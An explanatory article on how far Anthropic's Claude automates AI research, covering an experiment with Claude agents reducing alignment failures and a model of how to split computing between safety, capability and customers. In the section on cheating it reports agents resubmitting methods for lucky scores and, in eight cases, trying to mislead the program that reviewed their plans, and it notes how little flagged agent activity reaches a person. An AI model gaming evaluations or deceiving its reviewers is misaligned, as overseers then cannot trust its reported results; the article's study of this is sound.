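Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The company divided the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task, such as designing experiments and repairing broken training runs, according to Globaia, whose website charts AI progress. Anthropic then used Slack messages and other internal records to rate the work on a scale developed by Epoch AI, Mint reported.

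The scale runs from level 0, where people work without AI, to level 5, where AI works alone. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, where Claude "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or 4, and none had reached level 5.

Claude itself did the rating. When Anthropic compared Claude's ratings with its staff's, they were identical 59% of the time and within one level 97% of the time. Two staff members who rated the same task agreed only 35% of the time, so Claude wasn't an unusually erratic rater, but the scale leaves a lot to judgement. Claude and the staff differed by one level in 38% of the comparisons, and one level is the difference between work Claude leads and work it shares. The comparison also can't reveal an error that Claude and the staff share, such as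 overlooking the time people spend correcting Claude's work. The rise over six months is therefore more convincing than the exact figure of 26%.

METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* points out that what outsiders know about research automation depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

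The 26% covers capability and safety research together, so it doesn't show how much safety research Claude can lead.

### Agents and researchers work on the same failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides more direct evidence. In this August 2026 experiment, researchers from Anthropic and its fellowship programme gave Claude agents ten known alignment failures to reduce in small language models.

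| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request in disguise |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in a document or tool output |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret actions for an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
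| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Meets the letter of a goal but not what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and sent the result to a separate program for scoring. It then read the other agents' results and tried again. On each test, the score was the fraction of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

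fraction = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.8 would therefore get 50%. Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests per failure with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. For example, the geometric mean of 64% and 4% is √(0.64 × 0.04) = 16%, whereas the ordinary average is 34%. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

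The leading methods reduced all ten failures, including on tests the agents had never seen, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose ideas, and together they produced 30 for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the human baseline was weak on three of the seven, where no human idea both improved safety and preserved the model's general abilities.

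Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't see how their ideas performed and then improve them. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts per failure, while the researchers supplied about four ideas for each. If all 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the top-scoring method would look about five points better than it really was. Researchers at AI companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might also have produced better ideas.

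The difference in cost is harder to dismiss. An agent cost about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the processors they used to train models. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

The agents also did about as well choosing their own direction as they did starting from a human idea that Chen and colleagues gave them. But they relied heavily on people's earlier work. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on the same published approach, and in a single trial without the survey of earlier research, their score fell from 29% to 21%.

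In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an alignment audit, close to the 72% scored by the model Anthropic released. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the same ten failures.

### The work that still needs people

People had chosen all ten failures and the tests for them. The choice of tests mattered because when agents worked to improve results on a single test, the improvement didn't carry over to others. Epoch AI's map of 62 tasks in AI research shows a similar division of work across frontier companies. AI typically leads in writing code and launching training runs, while people decide what to work on, what to release and how to allocate computing power.

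AI may be catching up with human researchers in choosing what to do next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes 129 moments when one of the company's researchers had taken a wrong turn. Claude models saw the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another Claude model, which knew how the session had ended, judged that the best model of November 2025 made a better choice than the researcher 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 64% of the time. Anthropic had picked moments when people chose badly, so this doesn't mean Claude has better judgement overall. Choosing the next experiment is also a much narrower task than deciding which danger deserves a team.

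Somebody must also decide which results to trust. In April 2026, Claude agents worked on whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% of it, for about $18,000, but their result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. Someone who looked only at the score might have thought the problem was nearly solved.

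Agents sometimes cheat, too. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most often an agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a lucky score, but in eight cases it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plan. AI also did the checking here, and people can inspect very little of what agents do at full scale. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flags about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and about 50 of them reach a person.

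Noticing a danger that no test covers is the hardest work to hand over to AI systems. An agent can't improve a score that doesn't exist, and before July 2026 it seems nobody had a test for hundreds of agents cooperating to attack another company. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict new failures from those of earlier models, and building tools that turn a few examples of a failure into a test. Such tools might shorten the time between discovering a failure and fixing it, but somebody still has to recognise that the first examples matter.

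Some failures appear only after days of work, which would slow agents down as well. If each of the 150 attempts took three days instead of half an hour, five agents would need 90 days to finish them. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get.

### Where extra computing for safety could come from

Agents make computing more important, because a company with enough processors can add AI researchers without hiring anyone. Gan models a company that divides its computing among capability research, safety research and customers. Any increase in safety's share has to come out of the other two. Gan assumes starting shares of 50% for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers.

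The model covers the 18 months it would take, at full speed, to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts. A regulator wants to lower the chance that people lose control of AI during this period, but limits how much service customers give up and how long progress can be delayed. Safety knowledge grows at a rate proportional to

½ + ½ × √(s / 5%)

where s is safety's share of computing. Half of the learning needs no dedicated computing, since a company also learns from the models it already runs. Doubling safety's share to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

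Taking computing from customers reduces their service immediately. Taking it from capability research makes them wait longer for better models, and for the computing that will be released when capability research ends. The second delay is a large loss if customers can use that computing. In Gan's main example, taking extra safety computing from customers now causes the smaller loss if they could use more than 63.5% of all computing after capability research ends. Below that share, taking it from capability research does.

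The table shows the best constant shares when customers may lose service worth up to 11.5% of what they would otherwise get over the 18 months.

| Case | Capability | Safety | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting shares | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Customers could later use all the freed computing | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 58% |
| Customers could never use more than 45% | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 55% |

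Timing matters more than the source here, because knowledge gained early reduces all the danger that follows. If customers pay and the company puts over a third of its computing into safety at the start, then cuts back later, the chance falls to 51% at the same cost to customers.

A sceptic might reject the 75%, which comes from an AI Futures Project example. But when Gan lowers it to 25%, the break-even point stays at 63.5%, and the plan that spends early reduces the risk to 14%. So people who disagree about the danger could still agree on where extra safety computing should come from. They might not agree on whether to provide it, because Gan assumes a sacrifice by customers and doesn't calculate how large it should be.

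Other assumptions matter more. If capability research took more than 64% of computing instead of 50%, it would be the cheaper source of computing regardless of how much customers could use. Paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026, so Gan concludes from those accounts that Anthropic should slow capability research. However, not all of the remaining 73% or more went to research, so the true research share could be below 64%.

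The answer also depends on how much safety research can achieve. If it were only a tenth as productive as Gan assumes, customers would be the better source in both cases in the table, because extra time would teach the company little. If the company still learned over time but extra computing added less to what it learned, slowing capability research would look better. A shortage of people to direct the agents, which Gan's model doesn't include, could have that effect, because a safety team that can't check its agents' results would gain more from extra months than from extra processors.

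### Will cheap AI labour end the shortage?

At $4 an hour, agents could do much of the work that safety teams now lack people for. But they are best at well-defined experiments, which junior researchers often run, and hundreds of people already compete for junior posts. Senior researchers who can choose problems and judge results are scarcer. If such a researcher spends 30% of her time on those two tasks and agents take over everything else, she can complete at most 1 / 0.3 = 3.3 times as many projects. That would be a large gain, but her time would still limit the team's output even if agents were free.

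Companies may divide AI labour between safety and capability much as they have divided their staff, with most of it going to capability. Pay and career prospects don't deter agents from safety work, and companies don't need to recruit them. The division would therefore depend less on researchers' job choices and more on the company's interests. Agents' safety work would still use computing power that could improve a product or serve a customer.

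There is little evidence on whether companies divide AI-run research between safety and other work in the same proportions as before. In Anthropic's sample week, safety's share of computing was twice as high in research carried out by AI as in research overall, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. This may only be because safety tests are easy to automate. Still, agents are likely to do more safety research than people alone could, mostly on failures that are easy to measure or that bother customers, rather than on rare disasters, which meet neither condition.

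More safety research may not be enough if capability research speeds up faster. If agents increased the pace of capability research by 100% but safety research by only 50%, companies would do 25% less safety research for each step in capability (1.5 / 2 = 0.75). Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data may not show whether automation speeds up capability more than safety, and they propose measurements that could. METR's review of Anthropic could have provided some of that evidence. According to Globaia, the review was due to include a check of how the company divides its computing between safety and capability research, but Anthropic dropped the check before METR had reached any conclusions.
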